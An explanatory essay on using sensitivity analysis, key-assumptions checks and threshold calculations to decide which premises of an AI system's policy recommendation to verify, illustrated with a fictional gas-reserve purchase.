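# Sensitivity analysis for choosing which premises of an AI recommendation to verify

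## What does it mean to check the premises of an AI recommendation?

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a conclusion changes when its inputs change. Engineers and economists use it to learn which inputs to their models make a real difference to the result. It applies just as well to advice. When an AI system advises a government to buy something or a company to build something, the advice depends on claims about the world, and usually only some of those claims could make the advice wrong if they were false. People who must act on the advice, and have time to check only a handful of claims, can use sensitivity analysis to choose which ones.

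A recommendation is the option that an adviser tells someone to choose from a stated set. A premise is a claim about facts, causes, values or likelihoods that the recommendation depends on, whether or not the adviser states it. An assumption is a premise that people accept without direct evidence. A premise is load-bearing if a different option would be best were the premise false. Checking a premise means looking for evidence on it that does not come from the adviser. The verification budget is the time, money and expertise available for checking before the decision is due.

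Leaders do take advice from AI systems, or at least profess to trust it. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports an August 2026 survey in which 32.8% of 503 US executives who use AI at work said they trusted it more than their own judgment. (The survey did not measure whether they act on its advice.)

An incident from the spring of 2026 is a more useful example, because a real decision depended on a single claim. During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their story relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US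 to board China ship* (2026). House Judiciary Democrats (2026), summarising CNN's findings in a letter to President Trump, write that the report's author had relied on an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake while the forces were still preparing. The case for boarding depended on what the ship was carrying, which people could check without taking a view on American policy towards China.

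Judging a strategic recommendation as a whole is much harder. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) debate how far AI can do the work of a strategist. Felipe Csaszar, who thinks that in principle it can, calls strategy a largely "nonverifiable domain". Strategy lacks the clear signal that a chess program gets from winning or losing. Csaszar worries about how an AI system could learn without such a signal, but a leader judging a particular strategy lacks it too. The results arrive years later, if at all, and one result proves little. A country that buys emergency gas and never needs it may still have been right to insure against a shortage.

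The premises of a recommendation are often narrower than its conclusion, which makes some of them checkable. Hardly anyone is an expert on whether a particular country should buy a gas reserve, but many engineers know how fast a storage cavern fills, and a diplomat who has spent ten years working on the supplier country can say something useful about the risk of a cut-off. A leader without either kind of expertise can ask someone who has it.

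The main obstacle to checking every claim is time. At two working days per claim, a memo with forty claims would keep three analysts busy for more than five weeks, and they are unlikely to have all the necessary expertise in engineering, law, diplomacy and economics. In the formal model of strategy that Gans describes in *AI as strategist*, a strategist likewise has to choose what to investigate because investigation takes resources. Gans also expects AI to reduce the resources needed, which raises the possibility of having a second AI system check every claim the first one made. For claims that a document can settle, this may allow many more checks. It helps less where a check requires a site visit or a seller's binding offer, and two systems with similar training may make the same mistake.

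Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, points out that anyone can check whether the sources a chatbot cites fit its answer, provided somebody sets aside resources for the job. Bryson adds that the chatbot may not have generated its answer from those sources. A successful check therefore supports the claim but reveals little about how the system arrived at it.

### The gas reserve

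A fictional case, with invented figures throughout, makes the vocabulary concrete. A government gets much of its gas from one foreign supplier and fears losing it next winter. It asks an AI system whether to buy an emergency reserve or do nothing. The system recommends buying, on these premises:

- Buying costs 2 billion, and the government pays this whatever happens later.
- A supply cut-off has a probability of 0.30.
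- The reserve has a probability of 0.9 of being full in time.
- If the cut-off comes and the reserve is full, it saves the country 10 billion in damage. Otherwise it saves nothing.

We can combine these by computing an expected value. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.25, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 0 = 25. No ticket pays exactly 25, but a large number of them would pay roughly that much on average.

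For the reserve there are three possible futures (amounts in billions):

| Future | Probability | Result of buying, compared with doing nothing | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, reserve full | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2.16 |
| Cut-off, reserve not full | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 | −2 | −0.06 |
| No cut-off | 0.70 | −2 | −1.40 |

The last column adds up to 0.7 billion. Because the cost is the same in every future, a shorter calculation gives the same answer: 0.30 × 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 0.7. This is the net benefit of buying, which is the expected gain minus the cost. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero by definition, so buying has the higher net benefit.

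The sum assumes that the government is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result and not how widely results vary. Buying gives the government a 73% chance of being 2 billion worse off and a 27% chance of being 8 billion better off, which a risk-neutral government would value the same as a certain gain of 0.7 billion. Real governments may value it differently. Like insurance, a reserve pays off in the worst winters, so a cautious finance minister might value it at more than 0.7 billion. A minister facing an election might value it at less, for fear of the likelier outcome, headlines about 2 billion spent on gas that nobody burned.

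The calculation also assumes that the premises are independent, meaning that whether the cut-off happens has no bearing on whether the reserve fills in time, and that learning one premise is wrong gives no reason to revise another. If they are not independent, multiplying 0.30 by 0.9 may not give the probability of a cut-off with a full reserve.

### Fact, forecast, cause and value

The four premises include different kinds of claims, which affects what anyone can find out before the money is spent.

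The price is a matter of fact if the seller has made a binding offer. Claims of fact concern how things are or were, and someone with access can usually check them in advance, by reading the contract or inspecting the cavern. The cargo of the Chinese ship is also a matter of fact, though the only difficulty in checking it may be getting access to the hold.

The chance of a cut-off and the chance of filling the reserve in time are both forecasts. People can check the basis for a forecast beforehand, such as how often the supplier has cut off its customers in the past or how well earlier forecasts from the same source turned out. They can't compare the forecast with the outcome until later, and even then a single winter would not settle whether 0.30 was the right chance of a cut-off, since a cut-off can also happen when the chance is 0.05.

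A forecast often comes mixed with a claim of fact. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, describes a December 2025 meeting at which, according to an official who was there, President Trump spent hours asking questions of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. According to a letter from House Judiciary Democrats, he asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. Maduro's unpopularity was a claim of fact that polls or people who knew the country could have tested at the time, while the celebration was a forecast. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later, though The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) makes clear that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation.

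The 10 billion figure is a causal claim that a full reserve would make that much difference in a cut-off. It compares a winter with the reserve to a winter without it, and the country will live through at most one of them, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier shortages in countries with and without storage, or from a model of the gas network. Such evidence is usually weaker than the evidence for a plain fact.

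For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) ran interviews, focus groups and a tabletop exercise across UK intelligence and government. They found that national security decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes, and trusted AI-derived intelligence more when sources that did not involve AI supported it. The research dates from 2023 and early 2024, so it records attitudes to much weaker systems, but even a stronger system cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. In the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, Teppo Felin argues that AI only recombines past patterns and cannot do the forward-looking causal reasoning that strategy needs. Csaszar replies that humans, too, learn only from the past. Checking a premise does not require settling this debate, because a causal claim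 needs the same evidence whether a person or an AI makes it.

Money figures can easily hide value premises. To arrive at 10 billion, someone has to decide how much a week of unheated flats matters compared with a week of idle factories. Risk neutrality is a value premise too. Gans separates prediction, which AI makes cheaper, from judgment, the ability to define goals and weigh trade-offs, and value premises belong to judgment. A leader can check before the decision whether the government, or the public it answers to, actually holds the value in question, sometimes just by asking. Inspection can't show the value itself to be false, as it could a claim about a ship's cargo. This may be the one kind of premise that a minister is better placed to check than the experts are.

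### Doubt, ease and dependence

People check a claim because it looks doubtful, because it is easy to check, or because the decision depends on it. These reasons often lead to checking different claims.

Suppose the AI system's memo also mentions that the gas reserve would create 4,000 permanent jobs. That looks absurd for a cavern with some valves on it, and an irritated official might spend a day demolishing it. But jobs appear nowhere in the sum, and the net benefit stays at 0.7 billion whether the true figure is 4,000 or 40. Or suppose the memo gives the date of the supplier's last cut-off. Anyone can look that up in a minute, and if the date is off by a week, nothing follows for the purchase. (A wrong date might lower one's trust in the rest of the memo. That is a fair reason to look, but it concerns the adviser's general reliability and not this decision.)

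The probability of a cut-off, on the other hand, may look reasonable and take weeks to check, but the decision to buy the reserve depends on it. If the probability is 0.15 instead of 0.30, the expected saving is 0.15 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.35 billion, which is less than the reserve costs, so doing nothing is the better option. The threshold is the value between 0.15 and 0.30 at which the best option changes.

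Choosing which premises to check by how doubtful they seem works especially poorly with AI-written advice. Csaszar warns that the fluency of AI models can induce overconfidence, and readers may never suspect a false claim that is written well and confidently. Choosing the premises that are easiest to check also introduces a bias, because it directs effort towards facts with a public source and away from forecasts and causal claims, where much of the uncertainty in a strategic decision tends to lie.

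Sensitivity analysis measures how much a recommendation depends on each premise. Doubt matters too, because checking a premise that everyone rightly regards as certain is worth nothing, however much depends on it. The value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, accounts for both. That value then has to be weighed against the effort and expense of the check.

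### When the premises are true and the advice is wrong

True premises do not guarantee a sound conclusion. The reasoning that joins them may be faulty, as it would be in the gas case if the premises were not independent. Suppose the chance of a cut-off really is 0.30 and the chance of filling the reserve in time really is 0.9, but every failure to fill it happens in a winter with a cut-off, because the supplier starts holding back gas months ahead. Then the chance of a cut-off with a full reserve is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and not 0.27. The expected saving is 0.20 × 10 = 2 billion, which is exactly the cost. The net benefit of 0.7 billion has vanished, although each of the four listed premises is true. (One could call independence an unstated fifth premise, and say that this one was false. The practical trouble is the same, since nobody wrote it down.)

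The list of options may also be too short. Perhaps the government could pay factories to burn less gas during a cut-off, at a net benefit of 1 billion, and would not need both schemes. Buying the reserve would then be the wrong choice even if all the premises were true and independent. The AI system would have missed this because it compared the reserve only with doing nothing.

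## How are the premises found, including the unstated ones?

A reader could copy the four listed premises from the gas memo, but not the unstated one about independence. The CIA's 2009 manual *A Tradecraft Primer* describes a procedure intelligence analysts use to find both kinds, called the key assumptions check. The manual teaches analysts to examine their own judgments, but a reader can use the check just as well on someone else's.

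### The key assumptions check

An online summary of *A Tradecraft Primer* lists four steps for the check. Analysts first write down the analytic line, meaning their current judgment on the question. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the line to hold. Next they challenge each premise. Finally they keep only the premises the line needs and consider what information would disprove each one.

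*Key Assumptions Check*, a separate summary of the technique, recommends doing this at the start of a project, though it can also help before a judgment becomes final or when a group has worked on an issue for so long that its members have stopped questioning it. It gives these questions for the challenge, here slightly reworded:

- How confident are we that the assumption is correct, and why?
- What circumstances or information might undermine it?
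- Is it a key uncertainty or a settled fact?
- Could it have been true in the past but be less true now?
- If it is wrong, would the analytic line change significantly?

Most of these questions are about how doubtful a premise is. Only the one about changing the analytic line is about whether the conclusion depends on the premise, and it is nearly the same as the test for a load-bearing premise. They differ because an intelligence judgment can shift by degrees, while a recommendation either changes or stays the same. An error that cut the net benefit of the gas reserve from 0.7 billion to 0.3 billion would significantly change the analysis but not the recommendation to buy.

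The primer's worked example is the hunt for the sniper who shot people around Washington, DC, in 2002. The initial working assumption was that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. A key assumptions check splits that profile into five claims and assesses each one:

| Assumption | Assessment in the example | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
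| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | He was |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | He had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out others carries some risk | He was Black |
| He has military training | Possible, but no reason to exclude untrained suspects | He was an army veteran |
| He is driving a white van | Credible witness, but over 70,000 white vans in the suburbs | He drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

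"Acting alone" received the same rating as "male", and it was false. Anyone who spent their time on the shakiest-looking assumptions would have left it until late, and might have started with military training, which was correct. Asking what depends on each assumption is more useful here. If the white van was right, the police still had more than 70,000 vans to look through. If it was wrong, officers watching for vans would let a blue saloon drive past. So the assumption could do a lot of harm and not much good. (The example dates from after the arrests, and its author knew which assumptions had failed. Whether the technique helps people who don't know the answer is a matter for evidence on its use in practice.)

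### Linchpins

The emphasis on dependence goes back to an earlier failure at the CIA. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) describes how analysts repeatedly judged, in the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. So many analysts held this assumption that they rarely examined it, and they did not explicitly recognise how heavily their conclusion depended on it. Iraq had suffered losses in the war with Iran, but the analysts were wrong to infer that it would therefore wait before starting another.

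Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1995, responded with what became known as linchpin analysis. Analysts were to identify the factors most likely to decide the outcome and state them as the basis for their conclusion. According to a blog passage titled *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, many CIA officers disliked academic language, so MacEachin called key variables "drivers" and the assumptions about them "linchpins". In the Kuwait case, Iraq's state of recovery was a driver, and the claim that it would keep Iraq from fighting for several years was a linchpin.

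MacEachin also wanted policymakers to hear which linchpins had thin evidence, or none beyond past practice and extrapolation. Davis explains that analysts were then to look for plausible events that could invalidate a linchpin and for early signs that the judgment needed revising. MacEachin called this forecasting, and called simply asserting a bottom line "fortune-telling".

The idea is now part of the written standards for US intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issues these as *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should also explain what follows for their judgments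 if the assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would alter those judgments. Under a separate standard on uncertainty, they should explain how, and how much, a judgment depends on assumptions.

Later amendments to the directive dealt with training and the office that handles complaints, and did not change the passage on assumptions. ODNI's archived *Intelligence Community Directives* page still lists Directive 203, under a notice that the community's policies are under review.

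The directive binds intelligence agencies, not chatbot makers, but a minister can apply its demands to an AI adviser by asking which assumptions the recommendation depends on and what the adviser would recommend if each were false. The second answer helps a busy reader decide where to start, which a bare list of thirty assumptions does not.

### The check applied to the gas memo

The analytic line in the gas case is short. The government should buy the reserve, because the expected saving of 2.7 billion exceeds the price of 2 billion. The four stated premises supply the numbers. To find the unstated ones, it helps to ask what the calculation leaves out: which options it never compares, what it treats as staying the same after the purchase, and what has to happen physically for the benefit to arrive. Those questions turn up at least four more premises:

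| Unstated premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| No option missing from the memo is better | The government should choose the missing option |
| Buying does not provoke the supplier | The purchase itself makes a cut-off more likely |
| Pipelines can carry the gas from the cavern to where people need it | A full reserve saves less than 10 billion, perhaps nothing |
| The reserve is worthless after next winter | Buying is better than the memo claims |

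Someone has to think of a missing option, such as paying factories to burn less gas, because inspecting the numbers in the memo won't reveal it.

The premise about the supplier needs more work. Suppose the supplier sees the purchase as preparation for a confrontation, which raises the probability of a cut-off from 0.30 to 0.45. The memo's formula then gives 0.45 × 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 2.05 billion, so buying looks better than before, which is absurd. The formula counts the damage the reserve prevents in a cut-off, but not the damage from the extra cut-offs the purchase causes.

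A correct comparison requires a figure that the memo never gave, the total damage from a cut-off. Say this is 15 billion without a full reserve and 5 billion with one, which keeps the saving at 10 billion. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 billion. If it buys, a cut-off does an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 billion in damage, and there is the price to pay as well:

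| Probability of a cut-off after buying | Expected loss if the government buys | Net benefit of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 + 0.20 × 6 = 3.2 | 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3 |
| 0.30 | 2 + 0.30 × 6 = 3.8 | 4.5 − 3.8 = 0.7 |
| 0.45 | 2 + 0.45 × 6 = 4.7 | 4.5 − 4.7 = −0.2 |

With the probability unchanged, the net benefit is 0.7 billion, as in the memo. At 0.45, the government would do better to buy nothing. The 0.20 row is included because the purchase might also lower the probability, since a supplier has less to gain from threatening cut-offs that do less damage. The premise "Buying leaves the supplier's behaviour unchanged" would then be false, but the recommendation would be stronger.

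The premise that the reserve is worthless after next winter is the easiest to drop at the last step of the check. It is almost certainly false, since caverns last for decades, and an analyst looking for errors in the memo would probably report it. But correcting it only adds to the benefit of buying, so the choice between buying and doing nothing doesn't depend on it.

### More than one line of support

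The last step of the check, keeping only what must be true, is harder when a recommendation has several independent reasons behind it. A line of support is a set of premises that together are enough to make the recommendation right. A premise is load-bearing if it appears in every line, but it may not be if it appears in only one of several, because the recommendation can still be right without it.

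Suppose a neighbouring country offers to rent spare space in the cavern for 2.2 billion, which it would pay whether or not a cut-off comes. The government now has two reasons to buy, and each is enough to cover the price of 2 billion:

| What turns out to be false | Net benefit of buying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 + 2.2 − 2 = 2.9 |
| There is a risk of a cut-off | 0 + 2.2 − 2 = 0.2 |
| The neighbour will pay rent | 2.7 + 0 − 2 = 0.7 |
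| Both of these | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |
| The cavern can hold gas | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

The recommendation depended on the risk of a cut-off only until the neighbour made its offer. It still depends on the cavern being sound, since a leaking cavern is useless for storage and nobody will rent it. If the government has time for only one check, it should probably send an engineer to inspect the cavern.

The cut-off risk and the rent should both stay on the list even though neither is load-bearing alone, because the government loses 2 billion if both fail. They could easily fail together. The neighbour presumably wants storage because it fears the same supplier, so a peace agreement with the supplier could end both the cut-off risk and the neighbour's need to rent. Both lines therefore depend on the unstated premise that the supplier will stay hostile, and that premise is load-bearing.

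A reason can also support a recommendation without being sufficient on its own. A rent of 1 billion would not justify the purchase alone, but it would keep buying the better option if the probability of a cut-off turned out to be 0.15, since 1.35 + 1 − 2 = 0.35 billion.

Two recent methods for processing arguments by machine find something close to the load-bearing premises, but not quite the same. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes an automated system that rebuilds arguments as logical proofs, including their implicit premises. In 32.2% of its reconstructions, some premises played no part in proving the conclusion. A logic program then deletes those premises, but only if no valid proof uses them. In the gas case, it would delete the premise about the 4,000 jobs and keep those about the cut-off risk and the rent, since each belongs to a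 valid line of argument. The resulting list includes every premise that matters to at least one line, so it is longer than a list of the premises that matter to all of them.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) uses a deletion test to produce training problems with missing information. A program removes one sentence containing a number from a problem and asks a language model whether anyone could still solve it. If not, the sentence counts as essential, and otherwise as redundant. Applied to the gas memo, deleting one premise at a time would label the cut-off risk redundant and the rent redundant too, and miss that the government needs at least one of them. It would also skip every premise without a number in it, such as the soundness of the cavern. (The test was never meant for policy memos, but a hurried reader who asks "could we do without this one?" line by line is doing much the same thing.)

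### Assumption logs

The *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft guide with a template, suggests recording each assumption in plain English with its basis, a numerical value and range where possible, the names of reviewers and a date for the next review. Each entry also gets a quality rating of red, amber or green, and a sensitivity score of low, medium or high. Rating the two separately distinguishes how doubtful an assumption is from how much the recommendation depends on it. An entry for the provocation premise might give the probability of a cut-off after buying as 0.20 to 0.45, with quality red and sensitivity high.

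One field in the template records which other assumptions an entry depends on. In the gas case, the 0.9 chance of filling the reserve in time depends on the supplier not holding back gas beforehand. Anyone who revised the assumption about the supplier's intentions would see from the log that the 0.9 should be revisited too.

Keeping a log can also become a form-filling exercise. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), a study of machine-learning practitioners, found that checklist-style tools could obscure what follows from an assumption. Some participants said they had to make further assumptions to fill in the answers, usually with nowhere to record the evidence for them. One practitioner wanted a plug-in that would check every assumption automatically and return a score. Such a score would be of little use to a minister who needs to know which assumption to have investigated.

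### Asking a language model for the list

Language models can speed up the tedious work of finding assumptions in a long document. *LLM SATs FTW* (Roberts, 2025) presented a tool that lists the key assumptions in a finished report. Roberts tried it on a report by the company Strider Technologies about North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities. According to a summary of the accompanying blog post of the same name, the tool, running on GPT-4, produced 30 assumptions of "varying quality". The report was too long for the model, so the tool split it into chunks and searched each one separately. It therefore often missed evidence elsewhere in the report and could present a supported claim as an unsupported assumption.

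Current models can read a report of that length in one go, so that fault should be easy to fix. The sample output on Roberts's slides has another problem. One entry says the document assumes that North Korean IT workers use false identities and front companies to infiltrate Western businesses, but that reads like a claim the report was written to support. An unstated premise might be "the people behind these false identities are mostly North Korean, and not ordinary fraudsters using the same tricks". Readers could list a document's stated claims themselves by underlining them, though such a list is still useful for checking.

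Philosophers call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme, and researchers have now done a fair amount of work on getting computers to supply the missing part. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) argues that any plausible reconstruction needs both a close analysis of the argument's structure and knowledge of its subject. In the gas memo, for example, logic alone would reveal that the calculation holds the probability of a cut-off fixed, but seeing why that might be wrong takes some knowledge of the supplier.

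*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026) measured how often models state the assumptions behind their own work. The models had to build systems for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment, and a prompt told them to train only on people who had not received the intervention in question. This works only under certain assumptions. One is that people who received the intervention would, without it, have fared the same as people with similar records who did not receive it. Caseworkers might, for example, leave some families alone because a capable grandmother has moved in, without recording that she has. A system trained on those families would then underestimate the danger to children in families without such a grandmother.

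The initial set of models named at least one such assumption in 13 of 534 responses that followed the right procedure, or 2.4%. A set of frontier models did so in 95 of 450, or 21.1%. Models differed widely. On child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while the other frontier responses did so in 25 of 120. Naming a single assumption was enough to count, so the share of responses that stated everything the method needed can't be higher. A model may well do better when asked directly for its assumptions, which is a good reason to ask.

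Once an assumption is found, it still has to be verified. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of AI systems that draw conclusions from tables of data, found none that establishes or verifies the assumptions its analysis relies on. It recommends that systems state their assumptions, test them against the data where they can, and leave the rest for the user to judge.

The AI adviser that wrote the recommendation is a convenient source of premises, but it shouldn't be the only one. If it failed to consider the supplier's reaction in its memo, it may do so again when listing its assumptions, and its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. One alternative is to have a person or another system write the best case for the opposite recommendation, then see where the two cases rely on different premises. For the gas reserve, whoever argued for doing nothing would have a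 strong incentive to mention the supplier's reaction. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool for this kind of comparison between cases. In one scenario, an analyst sets out two competing judgments about whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years.

### Is anything missing?

Nobody can show that the list of premises is complete, however long it gets. If a search finds no other premise that the recommendation depends on, that may only mean that nobody thought of it. The *Assumptions and decision log guide* warns that an assumption missing from the log can, in the worst case, drastically affect the results without anybody realising.

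Adding premises until the conclusion strictly follows doesn't ensure that we have found the unstated ones. We can always make the argument valid by adding one sentence: "If all the premises listed above are true, buying is the best option." But that sentence is true only if there are no factories to pay, no angry supplier and no other trouble that the list leaves out, so it depends on all the missing premises without listing them.

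Comparing lists that analysts made separately gives at least a rough idea of how many premises are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one analyst lists 12 premises and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's premises. If the second analyst also found half of all the premises, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, so perhaps 4 are missing.

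This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every premise is equally easy to spot. In practice, both analysts list the obvious premises and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two lists from the same language model may overlap almost completely and still omit the same premise.

People who share a way of thinking have the same trouble. US intelligence failed to anticipate India's nuclear tests in May 1998, even though a new government that had promised them in its campaign had recently come to power. According to Davis, Admiral David Jeremiah's review warned analysts against assuming that foreign governments weigh risks and benefits as Americans would. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts more systematically to counter what he called the "everybody thinks like us" mindset.

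## How wrong must an estimate be before the recommendation changes?

Every estimate in the gas memo is probably wrong by some amount. The chance of a cut-off might be 0.28 rather than 0.30, but buying is better at either figure. A threshold shows how far one estimate can move before the recommendation changes, provided the others stay fixed.

### Four thresholds

On the memo's figures buying has a net benefit of 0.7 billion, and it stops being the better option when that falls to zero. To find the threshold for one input, we set the net benefit to zero, keep the memo's figures for the other three inputs and solve for the one left over:

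| Input | Memo's figure | Condition for zero net benefit | Threshold | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-off | 0.30 | p × 0.9 × 10 = 2 | 0.22 | 26% lower |
| Chance of filling in time | 0.9 | 0.30 × q × 10 = 2 | 0.67 | 26% lower |
| Loss avoided | 10 billion | 0.30 × 0.9 × L = 2 | 7.4 billion | 26% lower |
| Cost | 2 billion | 0.30 × 0.9 × 10 = C | 2.7 billion | 35% higher |

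A quicker way to get the same answers is to divide the net benefit by the amount it changes for each unit of the input. Each billion of avoided loss adds 0.27 billion to the net benefit, so the loss can fall by 0.7 ÷ 0.27 = 2.6 billion, from 10 to 7.4. This works whenever the net benefit changes at a steady rate as that one input changes.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses the term "switching value" for the level an estimate must reach to change the recommendation, and calculates one for an imaginary public project, Option Willow. Willow's benefits are worth £3,540,000 in present-day terms and its running costs £958,000, so the initial investment could rise from £2,000,000 to £2,582,000, an overrun of 29%, before the project stopped being worthwhile. The guide also tests equipment costs 20% and 40% above forecast, and each extra 20% takes £75,000 off a net value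 of £582,000. At that rate, equipment would have to cost about 155% more than forecast to reduce the net value to zero. An official with time to check only one of these two estimates should probably check the initial investment.

Thresholds also depend on which other options are considered. Suppose that paying factories to burn less gas, the option missing from the memo, would cost a fixed 1 billion and save 5 billion in a cut-off. If p is the probability of a cut-off, the net benefit in billions is 9p − 2 for buying the reserve and 5p − 1 for paying the factories. At p = 0.30, buying still wins, by 0.7 billion to 0.5 billion. Between 0.20 and 0.25, the government should pay the factories, and below 0.20 it should do nothing. The new option raises the threshold for buying from 0.22 to 0.25 without any change to the reserve itself, so leaving a decent alternative out of a memo makes its recommendation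 look safer than it is.

These calculations need a formula. If an AI system doesn't give one with its recommendation, the reader can often write a rough version from the premises. The reader can also ask the system again with different figures, though this has its own difficulties.

### Plausible ranges and the tornado diagram

The probability of a cut-off, the chance of filling the reserve and the loss avoided can each fall by the same 26% before the recommendation changes, because the formula multiplies them together. So the thresholds alone give no reason to check one of the three before the others. But a 26% error may be far more likely in a forecast of what a foreign government will do than in an engineer's estimate of how fast a cavern fills.

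Suppose the government asks people who know each subject for the lowest and highest figures they would find plausible. For the cut-off, they give the same range whether or not the government buys. We can then move each input across its range and see what happens to the net benefit (amounts in billions):

| Input | Plausible range | Threshold | Net benefit over the range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
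| Probability of a cut-off | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.65 to 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Loss avoided | 6 to 14 | 7.4 | −0.38 to 1.78 | 2.16 |
| Chance of filling in time | 0.8 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Cost | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 |

The ranges for the cut-off and the loss avoided include their thresholds. The ranges for the price and the filling time don't, so no plausible error in either would change the recommendation by itself.

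A tornado diagram plots this table. Each input has a horizontal bar that runs from its lowest net benefit to its highest, and a vertical line marks the original answer of 0.7. YHEC's *Tornado diagram* (2016), an entry in a health economics glossary, explains that the bars typically run from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom, which produces the funnel shape. For a decision between buying and doing nothing, it helps to draw a second vertical line at zero. The bars for the cut-off and the loss avoided cross it, and the other two do not.

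An input can have the widest bar in the diagram and still be unable to change the recommendation. The memo treats the reserve as worthless after next winter. If its later value could be anything from nothing to 3 billion, that input's bar would run from 0.7 to 3.7, wider than any other, but would never reach zero. Someone who checked the inputs in order of bar width would therefore spend the first week on one that cannot change the choice.

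The bars in a tornado diagram show only what happens at the two ends of each input's range. A spiderplot draws a line for each input, so the reader can see where it crosses zero. According to *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis*, a spiderplot gives more information about fewer inputs, and analysts should often use both.

### Errors that combine

A threshold assumes that everything else in the memo is right, which is rarely a safe assumption. Suppose the true probability of a cut-off is 0.25 and the true loss avoided is 8.5 billion. Neither figure has crossed its threshold, and with either error alone the government should still buy. With both, the net benefit is 0.25 × 0.9 × 8.5 − 2 = −0.09 billion, and it should not. The table shows these cases and two more:

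| Probability of a cut-off | Chance of filling in time | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 8.5 | −0.09 |
| 0.27 | 0.81 | 9 | −0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 12 | 0.16 |

In the fourth row, all three figures are 10% below the memo's, which is enough to make the recommendation wrong, although any one of them could have fallen by 26% alone without changing it. This kind of error is realistic, since an adviser who leans towards buying may overstate every estimate. In the last row, the errors go in opposite directions. The probability of a cut-off is below its threshold of 0.22, but the larger loss makes up for it, so buying is still right.

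When two inputs are uncertain, the threshold for each depends on the value of the other. If the chance of filling the reserve stays at 0.9, buying is worthwhile when the probability of a cut-off multiplied by the loss avoided exceeds 2.22 billion. The loss avoided must then be at least 8.9 billion at a probability of 0.25, 7.4 billion at 0.30, and 5.6 billion at 0.40.

### The corners of the cube

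Statisticians have long criticised changing one input at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against it, which *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) restates.

We can picture the ranges of a model's three inputs as a cube, with one direction for each input and the analyst's best estimates at the centre. If we move one input at a time to each end of its range and back, we reach the middle of every face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme at once. Every point we try lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills only about half of it. This share shrinks very quickly as the number of inputs grows, to 31% for the four inputs of the gas memo and 0.25% for ten. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman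 model* (2025) points out that even these figures overstate how much we explore, because the points we try form a thin cross inside the sphere and leave the rest of it empty.

How much this matters depends on the model's results in the corners. If each input changes the result by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the other inputs are, we can work out any corner from the one-at-a-time results, and Saltelli and colleagues accept the method for such linear models. We would still have to add the effects together, since two errors that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. In other models, the effect of changing two inputs together may differ from the sum of their separate effects, which a 2017 draft of the same paper calls an interaction.

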